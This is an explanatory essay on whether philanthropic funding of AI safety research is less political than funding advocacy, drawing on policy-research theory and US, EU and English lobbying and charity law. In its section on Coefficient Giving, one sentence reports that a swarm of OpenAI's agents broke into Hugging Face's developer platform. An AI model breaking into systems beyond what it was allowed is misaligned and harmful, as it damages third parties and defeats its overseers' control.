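# Whether funding AI safety research is less political than funding advocacy

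## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI safety research is work on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It ranges from pure mathematics to tests of finished products, and private donors fund much of it. Those donors could instead fund advocacy, which is any effort to win support for a cause or policy. Research is work meant to find something out without deciding the conclusion in advance. Many people think funding research is less political than funding advocacy. Whether they are right depends partly on how each kind of work affects governments and partly on what makes a private person's influence over a government acceptable.

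The dispute begins because rich donors who spend heavily on AI safety give it far more weight than most voters do. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, described an elite-led project on a technical subject that gets little public attention compared with climate change or animal welfare. The political theorist Rob Reich made a more general objection in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate in Asterisk. He called big philanthropy "the direction of private assets toward public influence" and said a democracy owes any such power scrutiny rather than gratitude.

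Reich's opponent in the debate was Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic funder of AI safety work. (Coefficient Giving also funds Asterisk, as the magazine discloses.) Berger concedes the gap but sees it as a reason for philanthropy. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said that philanthropy should take on "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but which half the population might never vote for.

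A donor who finds that too bold can reply more modestly that the money pays for research, not lobbying. Lobbying here means trying to persuade officials, directly or through the public, to adopt or reject a particular measure. Legal definitions are narrower and vary by statute. Reich's view is compatible with this reply. He approves of philanthropy that runs long experiments and then submits the results to a public free to reject them, and he thinks the danger of plutocracy grows as a donor moves towards changing public policy. Berger does not rely on this reply. He offers much the same justification for campaigns to build more housing, of which his organisation has been the largest funder, as for a malaria vaccine.

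### Two claims inside one defence

"It pays for research, not lobbying" contains an empirical claim and a moral one. The empirical claim is that funded research has smaller political consequences than funded advocacy. An activity's political consequences are the difference between what governments do and what they would have done without it. The moral claim is that the influence a donor gains through research is easier to justify than influence gained through advocacy.

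Suppose a donor pays for a study of a chemical in water pipes, the study finds that the chemical harms children, and forty governments ban it. The donor has changed more law than most lobbyists do in a career. Few people would call this an abuse of wealth, since anyone could check the finding and it might have come out the other way. The empirical claim fails in this case, but the moral claim survives. Now suppose a second donor secretly pays for honest studies, but only on questions whose answers are likely to suit him, and the studies have no effect. His funding is less consequential than the work of a registered lobbyist who names her client and argues openly, but it is arguably harder to defend.

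In practice people infer the second claim from the first, reasoning that research does little and so needs little justification. This assumes that the more effect a donor has, the more justification he owes. That assumption is plausible, but the size of the effect may not be the only thing that matters. Saunders-Hastings (2018), in *Plutocratic Philanthropy*, argues that the influence of elites can be undemocratic even when their motives are public-spirited and they bypass formal political institutions altogether. If so, avoiding legislators would not settle the moral question.

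### What donors can pay for

Research is only part of what an AI safety donor might fund, and the kinds of work have no sharp boundaries between them. The range starts with mathematical results on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intended. A few dozen specialists may read such a result, and no official will. Evaluations come next. They are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and their first readers are often engineers, but a government can base a rule on them. A policy brief summarises evidence for officials in a few pages and may include a recommendation. A fellowship can pay for a technical expert to spend a year in a government office. Model legislation is bill text that someone outside the legislature drafts for a legislator to introduce. Lobbyists' meetings about specific bills follow, and campaign advertisements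 for or against candidates are at the far end.

Hardly anyone disputes how to classify the proof or the advertisement. Work that falls between them is harder to classify, and a lot of the money in AI safety goes to it. Campos and Schiff report that the movement has encouraged its members to take up technical research, alongside policymaking and fundraising, as a way to bring about regulation, independent audits and export controls. Such research can be honest in every respect and still exist because of a political aim.

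### Four routes from research to policy

Research can affect what governments do in at least four ways: by framing the problem, supplying evidence, training people, and preparing options for when officials want one.

Carol Weiss, an American social scientist who studied how officials used research, gave the classic account of framing. In a 1977 article that Conaway recommends to people working between research and policy, Weiss observed that officials use research less to reach solutions than to "orient themselves to problems". She called this the enlightenment function of research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes her description of the process. Over time, and after much research, ideas filter into the minds of officials and the attentive public, then affect how policymakers define a problem and which options they examine. This is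 a form of agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and options officials consider, rather than which option they choose.

The field of AI safety began with money from a handful of private donors, and two small organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote most of the early influential articles on the risks of advanced AI. Campos and Schiff trace terms such as "alignment" from those articles into today's technical research and into policy, and they cite the creation of a US government AI Safety Institute as evidence. This evidence is only suggestive, because officials might have acted the same way without the vocabulary they now use.

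Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to picture research as most people do, supplying the missing evidence for a pending decision, which an official then makes. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 paper, lists the conditions that would have to coincide. There must be a well-defined decision and people with the authority to make it. The issue must turn at least partly on information, and someone must have identified which information. The findings must be clear and strong, must arrive while the officials are still deliberating, and must not run against strong political interests. These conditions do coincide, usually for narrow, low-level decisions, but Weiss judged that most studies have no discernible effect on policy. According to the National Research Council, US programmes that tied federal money to proof of effectiveness accounted for about $1.2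 billion of a $670 billion non-military discretionary budget in fiscal 2011, or under 0.2 per cent.

Research is also used as political ammunition. Weiss described debates in which the sides are already so fixed in their positions that new findings change nobody's mind. She noted that a study has a better chance of affecting the outcome if there are already partisans ready to use it. Partisans who use a study this way are engaged in advocacy, whatever its author intended.

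Weiss's work therefore partly supports the empirical claim and partly weakens it. Most single studies have little effect, which supports it. But over a decade or two, a body of work may change how everyone in a ministry understands the problem, which a lobbyist hired for one bill rarely attempts. Her work also supports the moral claim less than the word "enlightenment" suggests, because nothing reliably filters out false ideas as they spread this way. Sensational findings crowd out careful ones, and many of the ideas that catch on are partial or wrong, an outcome Weiss called "endarkenment".

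Training people is the most straightforward of the four routes. Governments in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have set up AI safety institutes, but Berger told Smith that they have struggled to keep staff. Philanthropy can pay for expertise before the state is ready to regulate, and he said the experts it supports "could then get hired by the regulators down the line". A donor who pays for training does not have to ask anyone to adopt a particular measure. The influence comes later, through what those experts know and whom they trust, so it is hard to trace to the gift.

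The fourth route, preparing options, comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of US federal policy on health and transport. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) sets out his theory that policy changes markedly when three separate "streams" meet. In the problem stream, attention suddenly shifts to an issue, perhaps after a disaster. In the policy stream, a workable solution already exists. In the politics stream, those in power have both motive and opportunity to act. The streams meet only briefly, in a "window of opportunity". Attention shifts within days, but a workable solution may take years because specialists have to propose it, amend it, estimate its cost and get used to it, a process Kingdon called softening. What he called policy entrepreneurs are therefore important, because they develop solutions in advance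 and wait for a problem to attach them to.

Kingdon compared these people to surfers, who wait for a big wave but do not make it. If a crisis would have produced some law anyway, the political consequence of a donor paying for a ready draft is the difference between the law that passed and the one legislators would have passed without the draft. That difference may still be large, since an official in a hurry uses whatever draft is ready.

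Cairney and Jones admire the theory's flexibility but also worry about it. Researchers can apply it to almost any case after reading a couple of chapters, and even among 41 studies hand-picked by an expert, few engaged seriously with wider policy theory. Later scholars also found that change sometimes comes fast and with little softening, when an issue moves to officials less committed to existing policy. Because the theory fits almost any case, it cannot by itself show that a given grant mattered, but researchers can use it to decide what to look for, namely who had a text ready and who had paid for it.

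### Lobbying as a subsidy

The comparison also depends on what lobbying is. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) begins with facts that fit poorly with the popular view that lobbyists buy votes with campaign contributions or persuade undecided politicians. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. The median contribution from a political action committee, through which US interest groups give to candidates, was well under $1,000. One careful study cited in the paper estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill for an extra $180 each. Legislators also meet with think tanks such as the Cato Institute, which have no campaign money to offer.

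Their explanation is that legislators already have opinions but lack the time to act on all of them. A legislator and her staff can do a limited amount of work, which they must divide between the lobbyist's issue and everything else she cares about. The lobbyist leaves her preferences alone and increases the amount of work she can do by supplying policy analysis, political intelligence (who will vote which way, what the committee chair wants) and labour such as drafting amendments and speeches.

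Suppose a legislator has 100 hours and spends 20 of them on the lobbyist's issue. If the lobbyist writes a speech for her that saves ten hours, and she divides her time as before, the issue gets only two more hours and the other eight go elsewhere. An ally who already spends 60 hours on the issue would give it six more. So a lobbyist does best by helping the keenest allies, which explains why lobbyists visit legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff think the help is more like a matching grant, because it grows with the legislator's own work on the issue. If the lobbyist adds an hour for each of hers, her 20 hours produce 40 hours' worth of progress, and she has a reason to move staff over from other business.

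The model predicts that lobbyists will help strong allies most, seldom approach the undecided, and leave opponents alone. Hall and Deardorff offer these predictions as hypotheses to test. They accept that vote-buying and persuasion sometimes occur, though under conditions they consider uncommon.

If the model is broadly right, lobbying is closer to research than most donors suppose. A good policy analysis is one thing lobbyists provide, and groups without money for elections can produce it as well as anyone. But by Hall and Deardorff's account, lobbyists differ from other sources of information in that they do specific tasks for a legislator, tailor their arguments to the common cause, and know where the bill stands. Publishing a paper on model behaviour involves none of this, while working with a committee aide to turn the paper into an amendment involves all three.

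The theory also complicates the empirical claim. Lobbying of this kind helps existing allies do more but does not create new ones, so where no legislator cares about a problem, there is nobody to subsidise. If research of Weiss's kind leads some legislators to care, then part of what lobbying later achieves depends on that research, and it is a mistake to credit the whole result to the lobbyist when comparing the two.

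### Five proposed tests

People who want a line between research and lobbying have drawn it in five different places.

- Purpose: work is research if those doing it mean to find something out, and lobbying if they mean to bring about a decision.
- Content: lobbying takes a side on a particular measure, whereas research reports findings and leaves the choice open.
- Audience: research addresses other researchers or the public at large, and lobbying addresses officials or the people who can put pressure on them.
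- Means of influence: research works by giving people reasons and evidence they can examine for themselves. Lobbying works through access, favours, labour or pressure.
- The funder's control: in research the donor cannot dictate the conclusion or suppress it, whereas a lobbyist's client decides what the lobbyist will argue.

The tests can give different results for the same piece of work. If an independent scholar writes a brief urging a Senate committee to vote for a specific bill, the brief is lobbying by its content and audience but may be research by the last test.

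### What "more consequential" could mean

The empirical claim also needs a measure, which could be total political influence or influence per dollar. For example, a donor might give $90 million to research and $10 million to lobbying over five years, with the research contributing decisively to two laws and the lobbying to one. The research would have more influence in total, but the lobbying would have four and a half times as much per dollar. Real influence can't be counted this precisely, and some laws matter more than others. A critic worried about how much power one person holds should look at the total. A donor who says that a gift to research is a smaller exercise of power than the same gift to a lobbyist is making a claim about influence per dollar.

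The length of the comparison matters just as much. A lobbyist's success or failure on a bill is usually clear by the end of the session, while the diffusion Weiss described takes years. A comparison that stops after twelve months will capture most of the effects of lobbying but miss most of the effects of research, which makes the empirical claim look stronger than it is. Histories of successful ideas err in the other direction because they leave out the many grants that went nowhere. This omission is a serious problem when a few successes account for nearly all of the effect. Berger told the Asterisk audience that Coefficient Giving models much of its giving on venture capital, where perhaps 1 per cent of the bets produce the value of the entire portfolio. If research grants follow this pattern, the average political effect per grant may be significant even though a typical grant has none.

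### Coefficient Giving and the money from AI

The total also depends on how much money there is, which may soon change. Coefficient Giving began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs and later became Open Philanthropy. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It took its present name in 2025 to mark its opening to other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that these donors gave more than $200 million that year. Berger (2026) writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than half. Smith puts its total giving since it began at $7 billion and its likely giving in 2026 at $2 billion. It funds global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI.

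In November 2025, Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation it had helped to start. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside body to analyse the breach. Berger says this sort of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

He also expects much more money. In his September 2026 interview with Smith he spoke of "$40-ish billion dollars a year" in new American philanthropy from AI wealth, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. It assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both complete their planned stock market listings, which Ransohoff estimated would create some $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and that the holders then give away about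 10 per cent of those assets each year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, rightly calls it a modelled projection, not a commitment. Berger had warned in July that the outcome depends on the valuations of two volatile companies and that the plausible range is much wider than a single number can show.

The payout rate is the less certain of the two conditions. Reich pointed out in the Asterisk debate that earlier generations of the wealthy gave away about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, the $400 billion that Berger used as a round figure in the debate would yield $4 billion to $6 billion a year. The 5 per cent that US law requires of private foundations would yield $20 billion. Even the full $40 billion would be modest compared with total American giving, which was $617.2 billion in 2025 according to Fortune (2026). Only some of the $40 billion would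 go to AI safety, though Berger expects historically large increases in that funding. Roughly half of the assets belong to the OpenAI Foundation, which he does not expect to defer to Coefficient Giving.

The source of the money complicates the donor's defence. The new donors' fortunes would come from the companies that safety researchers examine and that legislators may regulate. As Stan observes, independent scrutiny of the leading AI developers would then depend on those developers' market value.

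## Where the law separates research from lobbying

Tax officials need a clear distinction between research and lobbying because public money depends on it. An ordinary American charity is a 501(c)(3) organisation, named after a section of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts to it from their taxable income, but it may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. For a donor who saves 35 cents of tax on each deductible dollar, a $1 million gift to a charity costs $650,000, and other taxpayers in effect supply the rest. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $1 million. The limits on charities' lobbying therefore restrict how much lobbying taxpayers subsidise.

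### What counts as lobbying for tax purposes

The working definitions date from *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations*, final regulations that the IRS, the US tax authority, issued in 1990. Their current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, under *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*.

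A message is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on that legislation and goes to a legislator or a legislator's staff. A message to any other government official who may help to formulate the legislation also counts, but only if its principal purpose is to influence legislation. A message that refers to no specific legislation, or takes no view on it, is not direct lobbying. Specific legislation includes a proposal that nobody has yet introduced, provided the organisation supports or opposes it. For example, a charity that tells readers their state should copy a neighbouring state's law has referred to specific legislation.

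A message to the public counts as grassroots lobbying only if it also encourages readers to act. It can tell them to contact a legislator, give a legislator's address or telephone number, or supply a petition or postcard. Naming the legislators who are undecided or opposed, or who sit on the relevant committee, counts as encouragement too. Without any such encouragement, a charity can praise a pending bill to a million readers and call for its enactment without engaging in grassroots lobbying, although a special presumption covers paid mass media advertisements in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill. Much of what people call advocacy is therefore not lobbying for tax purposes.

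### Research that takes a side

The definitions also have an exception for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Despite the word "nonpartisan", a study may back a particular bill and still qualify, but it must contain a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to form their own opinion.

The eCFR illustrates this with invented pesticide studies. An organisation that gathers only evidence of harm and uses it to support a ban falls outside the exception. So does one that hands out a fact sheet citing the experiments that support its conclusion and omitting those that dispute it. A report that covers the costs of doing without pesticides as well as the costs of using them, and sets out the case for leaving them unregulated, qualifies even if it concludes that legislators should regulate promptly. The cases differ in whether readers get the contrary evidence,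 though their conclusions could be identical.

The organisation must also distribute the work fairly, and not only to people interested in one side. In another of the examples, two television programmes, one for each side of the pesticide debate, qualify if both air in prime time, but not if the programme for restriction airs at eight on a Thursday evening and the one against it at seven on a Sunday morning.

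Finally, the study must not directly encourage readers to act. For example, a study that supports a Senate bill and names the undecided members of the committee considering it would keep the exception, because naming them is only indirect encouragement. The study would lose the exception if the writer also told readers to write to those senators.

An AI safety institute could therefore publish a study that recommends a named licensing bill, send a copy to every senator, and have no lobbying to report, so long as the study also presented the case against the bill properly. This rule is a sensible way to decide what a tax subsidy should support, since a full account of the evidence is useful even to readers who reject the conclusion. But it gives no reason to expect the study to affect the bill less than a lobbyist would, and a balanced study may well persuade more senators than a one-sided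 one.

### Advice on request, and later use

Technical advice is also not lobbying if a legislative body or committee requests it in writing, in its own name, and every member can see the advice. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* adds that the advice need not be balanced, and that it may contain opinions if the committee asked for them or they relate directly to the material it requested.

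Who asks matters a good deal. In examples from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), an organisation sends a senator a report opposing a Supreme Court nominee. This exception does not apply if the senator's staff asked for the report by telephone, or even if the senator asked in a signed letter, because one senator is not a committee. If the committee considering the nomination writes to ask whether the nominee is qualified, the organisation may reply with a recommendation, and this does not count as lobbying. The exception fits awkwardly with Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as help for legislative allies, because an ally who can get a committee to send a letter may receive, as technical advice, some of the same help that a lobbyist would provide.

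The Treasury foresaw that an organisation might write a "study" as the first stage of a campaign. Under the subsequent-use rule, research can become grassroots lobbying if someone later sends it out with a direct call to action. The rule applies only to material that already took a view on specific legislation, and it never makes research count as direct lobbying. It also covers only spending in the six months before the material is first used in this way. If an organisation pays $1,000 towards a report in January and $500 in February, then first uses it in a campaign on 1 August, only the $500 can count as grassroots lobbying.

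Even within the six months, the research costs do not count as lobbying if lobbying was not the organisation's primary purpose in preparing the report, and that test is easy to pass. The eCFR describes an organisation that spends $5,000 on a balanced report about illegal drug use, primarily for a lobbying campaign. It keeps copies at its office, then mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to contact legislators. The $5,000 counts as lobbying. In a variant, the organisation first sends the report to universities and newspapers and advertises it in its newsletter. Only the mailing and the letter then count, because the IRS will treat the primary purpose as something other than lobbying, even though the organisation's plans have not changed.

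The presumption is even stronger when another group does the lobbying. If an unrelated group uses a research charity's report as ammunition, as Weiss observed partisans do, and attaches a call to action to it, the research costs remain non-lobbying costs unless there is clear and convincing evidence, including evidence of cooperation or collusion, that the charity prepared the report for that use.

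A closer parallel to AI safety work is a hypothetical organisation that researches and publishes minimum safety standards for electrical wiring. Electricians use the code widely, and several states write it into law. The organisation sometimes lobbies for its adoption, but the research still does not count as lobbying, because its primary purpose was public safety and the profession used the code independently of any statute. Only costs such as travel and photocopying for the lobbying visits count. By analogy, an institute that developed a standard test for dangerous AI capabilities could probably treat all its development costs as research, even if legislators later made the test compulsory.

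### Persuading a regulator

For tax purposes, legislation means bills, resolutions and similar measures before a legislature, or questions put to voters. It does not include rules made by an executive agency. In an eCFR example, an organisation is not lobbying when it sends the responsible agency a detailed set of proposed rules a week after a state passes a law on licensing day-care providers.

Trying to influence an agency's rules is not lobbying, according to Alliance for Justice's *Administrative Advocacy*, a guide for American charities, because the agency is interpreting an existing statute. The guide also excludes executive orders from the definition of lobbying. There is some logic in this if the aim is to keep subsidised money away from legislation. But under this definition, a charity that persuades the President to sign an order restricting AI development has not lobbied, while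 one that writes to a single state legislator in support of a bill with no chance of passing has. The exclusion covers suggesting that a park authority buy a piece of land, but not giving the authority a proposed budget to submit to the legislature, which counts as influencing legislation.

### What a $10 million charity may spend

A charity may choose to have the IRS measure its lobbying by expenditure, under section 501(h) of the tax code. It files a one-off form, and a sliding scale in the U.S. Code then fixes how much it can spend each year without penalty. For a charity that spends $10 million a year on its charitable purposes, the calculation runs as follows:

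- 20 per cent of the first $500,000 is $100,000.
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000 is $75,000.
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000 is $50,000.
- 5 per cent of the remaining $8.5 million is $425,000.

The total is $650,000, or 6.5 per cent of the budget. Up to a quarter of that, $162,500, may go to grassroots lobbying. A charity that does no grassroots work can spend the whole $650,000 on direct lobbying.

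A charity that exceeds a lobbying limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess. If it exceeds both the overall and grassroots limits, the tax applies to the larger excess. Suppose a charity with a $10 million budget spends $600,000 on lobbying, of which $250,000 is grassroots. The total is within the limit, but the grassroots spending is $87,500 too high, so the charity owes $21,875. A charity can also lose its exemption if it lobbies too much over a four-year period, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) sets the ceiling at 150 per cent of the total permitted over those years, which is $3.9 million for a charity whose budget stays at $10 million.

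The amount a charity may spend on lobbying stops growing at $1 million, which it reaches when the charity spends $17 million a year. Congress has not raised that cap since setting it in 1976. A research organisation with a budget of $100 million may therefore spend only 1 per cent of it on lobbying. It can still spend the rest on balanced studies that endorse bills, advice to committees, and any amount of persuasion about agencies' own rules.

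### How foundations may fund groups that lobby

The rules look much harsher for private foundations, which typically get their money from one person, family or company. A foundation cannot choose the sliding scale, and any money it spends on lobbying is a "taxable expenditure". The U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures* applies that term to spending on attempts to influence legislation or elections, among other things. Both the foundation and its managers can face the tax. The exceptions for balanced research and for advice on request still apply, however.

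A foundation may still give to charities that lobby, so long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* confirms that a foundation owes no tax on a general-support grant, which the charity may use as it likes, even if the charity spends it on lobbying. A grant for a specific project must not exceed the non-lobbying part of the project's budget. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying. A foundation can safely contribute up to $180,000. If it pays the full $200,000, it has made a taxable expenditure of $20,000.

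The foundation can rely on the charity's own budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures. In one example, a foundation pays for university research on pesticides, and the university spends part of the grant sending someone to testify to Congress on a pesticide bill. The foundation owes no tax on that part. But if a foundation learns that a charity spent $90,000 of a $100,000 project on lobbying, instead of the $50,000 the charity had forecast, the foundation can no longer rely on that forecast for later payments.

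These rules measure a donor's control by whether he directed money to lobbying, regardless of whether he knew it would be spent that way. A foundation can therefore give a charity unrestricted money because it admires the charity's lobbying, and owe no tax. Even a grant restricted to research may free up the charity's other income for lobbying. The separation still has some value, because the charity can change what it lobbies for and the foundation has no right to stop it.

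Many foundations are stricter than the law requires. Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* (2021) criticizes them for putting needless bans on lobbying into their grant letters to public charities. Grants to other bodies, including 501(c)(4)s, do carry extra duties. Adler & Colvin's *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee* (2017) lists them: the foundation must investigate the recipient beforehand, sign a written agreement with specific terms, obtain a report and tell the IRS about the grant. Many foundations without professional staff are reluctant to take on the paperwork. A donor's preference for research charities may come partly from this reluctance, as well as from any principle about political power.

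### Disclosure in Washington and Brussels

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 is instead meant to inform the public. Congress declared in the U.S. Code that representative government requires the public to know about paid lobbyists' efforts to influence federal decisions in both the legislative and executive branches. The Act therefore requires registration and reporting but doesn't limit spending.

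The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contacts with members of Congress, their staff, the President, White House staff and senior or policy-making officials elsewhere in the executive branch. These contacts can concern a bill, regulation, executive order, federal contract or nomination. Trying to persuade a senior regulator is a typical lobbying contact under the Act, although the tax rules mostly ignore it. Lower-level technical staff at agencies are often not covered.

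Under the Act, lobbying activities include background research "intended, at the time it is performed, for use in contacts". This covers even balanced research, because the Act has no exception for a full and fair exposition. A scrupulous study that an institute runs in order to brief a senator is therefore lobbying activity. If the institute runs the study for publication and only later decides to take it to the senator, the meeting may be a contact, but the research is not lobbying activity. Tax law's subsequent-use rule, by contrast, can reclassify research based on what an organisation later does with it. The Act's reliance on original intent is arguably a more accurate test of purpose, but intent is much harder to audit than later use.

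The Act also has wide exceptions. Material that anyone can read is not a lobbying contact, nor is testimony to a committee or a comment filed in a public proceeding. A written answer to an official's request for specific information is also exempt, even if the request is a telephone call from one senator's office. Someone who makes lobbying contacts counts as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one for a client and spends at least 20 per cent of her time for that client on lobbying activities over three months. A researcher who visits Congress twice a year is unlikely to qualify. Charities that already report lobbying to the IRS may use the tax definition to estimate their spending under the Act, so the Act's broader definition does not always lead to broader disclosure.

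The European Union's Transparency Register applies to research bodies more directly. Its current rules are in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which binds the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Parliament Magazine's *EU institutions reach agreement on new interinstitutional transparency register* reported a shift of focus from an organisation's legal status to an "activity-based approach", under which being a think tank does not exempt an organisation.

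Wired-Gov's *Agreement on a Mandatory Transparency Register* lists some of the activities covered when they are meant to influence EU policy or legislation, or how officials carry it out. They include organising meetings and events, answering public consultations, running communication campaigns, and preparing position papers or amendments. Policy institutes routinely do all of these, except perhaps run campaigns. The rules again require disclosure. Danuta Hübner, a member of the European Parliament who took part in the negotiations, summed up the principle as "no representation without registration". An institute must register before carrying out certain of these activities, but it can then argue for whatever it likes.

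### McGovern and the purposes of a trust

In England the comparable question is whether an organisation can be a charity at all. The leading case, *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982), concerned a trust that Amnesty International set up, hoping to get charitable status for some of its activities. Amnesty had been campaigning since 1961 for governments to observe parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (*Case Comment*, 1983). The trust's aims included researching human rights and putting several kinds of pressure on governments.

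Mr Justice Slade refused because a trust whose main objects include changing the law, at home or abroad, has a political purpose and cannot be a charity. A charity has to benefit the public, and English judges have traditionally declined to decide whether a change in the law would do so. But Slade accepted that a trust to research the observance of human rights and publish the results could be charitable.

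Four years later, as a Court of Appeal judge in *In re Koeppler's Will Trusts*, Slade explained that the research trusts in *McGovern* failed because they were mere adjuncts to the political purposes set out before them. They would have been charitable "if they had stood alone". The court in *Koeppler* approved a bequest for conferences whose participants came to exchange views and learn from one another.

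*Charity, Politics and the Human Rights Act 1998*, a legal article, stresses that the English rule does not ban political activity by charities. A charity may campaign in support of a charitable purpose, provided the campaign remains ancillary. A medical charity could therefore lawfully publish a pamphlet that would count against charitable status if it came from a trust set up to change the law.

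### Three documents under four sets of rules

Suppose an AI safety institute produces an evaluation report on a new model, a short brief endorsing a named bill, and a draft statute. The report gives results but no recommendation. The institute sends the draft statute to a sympathetic legislator in Congress, the European Parliament or the UK Parliament, depending on whose rules apply.

| Document | US tax law | Lobbying Disclosure Act | EU register | English charity law |
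|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | Not lobbying | Publication is not a contact, but the testing counts if staff did it for use in contacts | Outside, unless the aim is to influence EU policy | Charitable research, if it stands apart from any political main object |
| Brief endorsing a bill | Direct lobbying when sent to legislators, unless it is full and fair | A contact if sent privately to a covered official; exempt if published | Covered as a position paper | Permissible if ancillary to a charitable purpose |
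| Draft statute | Direct lobbying, unless a committee requested it in writing | Normally a contact | Covered, much like an amendment | Permissible if ancillary; fatal if changing the law is a main object |

The brief is the hardest to classify. A four-page brief that presents only one side of the argument is direct lobbying for tax purposes when it reaches a legislator. Adding a fair account of the opposing evidence can make it exempt research, even if the recommendation stays the same. The institute does not need to include either version in a lobbying disclosure if it only publishes the brief, but meeting privately with a senator to press the recommendation would be a lobbying contact in either case.

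Whether a draft counts as lobbying can depend on who receives it. The draft statute contains no exposition of evidence, so the research exception does not cover it. But if the institute rewrites the text as a proposed regulation and sends it to an agency, it no longer counts as lobbying under tax law, though it is still a contact under the Disclosure Act if the recipient is senior enough.

Even the evaluation report, which least resembles lobbying of the three, has no fixed legal status. Only the Disclosure Act and the EU register would treat the same text differently depending on whether the institute wrote it for engineers or for a meeting with a senator. An English court would consider the aims of the institute that published the report rather than the report itself.

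These disagreements reflect who has to apply the rules. An IRS auditor needs something visible on the page, so US tax law relies mostly on a document's content and audience, although its exception for balanced research comes close to a test of the means of influence. For foundations, it adds a test of the funder's control. Congress wanted to know who was approaching federal officials, so the Disclosure Act combines audience with purpose. The EU institutions care about what their visitors are trying to achieve, while an English court has to judge the purpose of a whole organisation, because charitable status belongs to the organisation and not to its reports.

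None of these officials has to determine whether a document changed a law, or whether the donor who funded it should have had that influence. A donor who says his money does not pay for lobbying may be right for the purposes of his tax return but wrong for those of the disclosure register, and in either case his claim does not address the money's political consequences.

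## How funded law-and-economics scholarship reached American judges

The tax definition of lobbying covers only legislation, so a charity that teaches economics to judges is not lobbying, however much the teaching changes their rulings. But American judges make a lot of law. When a statute is unclear, a federal appeal court's ruling binds later judges in the same region, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than one in a hundred of these rulings. From the 1970s, conservative foundations and large companies paid to spread an academic approach called law and economics among law professors and judges. Enough time has passed for economists to measure some of the effects.

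Scholars of law and economics judge legal rules by their costs and benefits. Suppose an injured customer sues a shopkeeper for not installing a $1,000 railing. If the railing would have removed a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 injury, the expected loss was only $500, and on this view the shopkeeper was not careless. In criminal law, the economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that penalties should outweigh the gains from crime even after allowing for the chance of not being caught. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, place this reasoning within mainstream economics. But early scholars in the field also wrote at length about the costs of labour and environmental regulation, and the field acquired a conservative reputation.

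### Why the donors chose scholarship

The standard history is *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles. Its publisher, Princeton University Press, describes a network of foundations and groups "designed to dislodge legal liberalism from American elite institutions", but says the network was built by trial and error rather than by following a grand strategy. The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative grant-maker whose archives Teles used, was one of the main funders.

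According to Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, Teles's most important finding is that lasting legal change requires both demand from voters or interest groups and a supply of trained advocates, law firms and judges who are able and willing to bring it about. The Objective Standard quotes Teles's view that the market for ideas is "institutionally sticky", so good ideas need entrepreneurs to spread them. A donor who shared this analysis had reason to pay for professorships and courses before paying for campaigns.

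In a 2009 post on the blog Crooked Timber, Henry Farrell distinguished two routes the money took. Olin and other rich donors supported law-and-economics programmes at many law schools, including Berkeley's, which was not conservative. Henry Manne, a law professor, built up George Mason University's law school as an explicitly libertarian institution.

Olin could fund law and economics in universities but could not decide what scholars did with it. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, drawing on Teles's book, moderate liberals increasingly dominated the field, rather than the free-marketeers Olin preferred. The field also became so mathematical that it was less useful to non-economists. If the test is how much control the funder has, this part of the programme looks like research.

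### Manne's course for judges

Manne had already taught economics to law professors at the University of Rochester. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014) describes him as a tireless organiser who learned to raise money from Olin and the Liberty Fund, another libertarian patron. In 1976 his Law and Economics Center, then at the University of Miami, began a course for sitting federal judges.

Companies helped to pay for it. Manne recalled writing to eleven major corporations, heavily emphasising antitrust law. Ten sent $10,000 each within a few weeks, and the last soon followed. In 1980 the Washington Post reported that the centre's 105 corporate contributors almost always had cases before a federal judge somewhere. Manne let any federal judge apply and admitted them in order of application, partly to avoid the charge that he was recruiting judges whom particular contributors wanted to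 influence.

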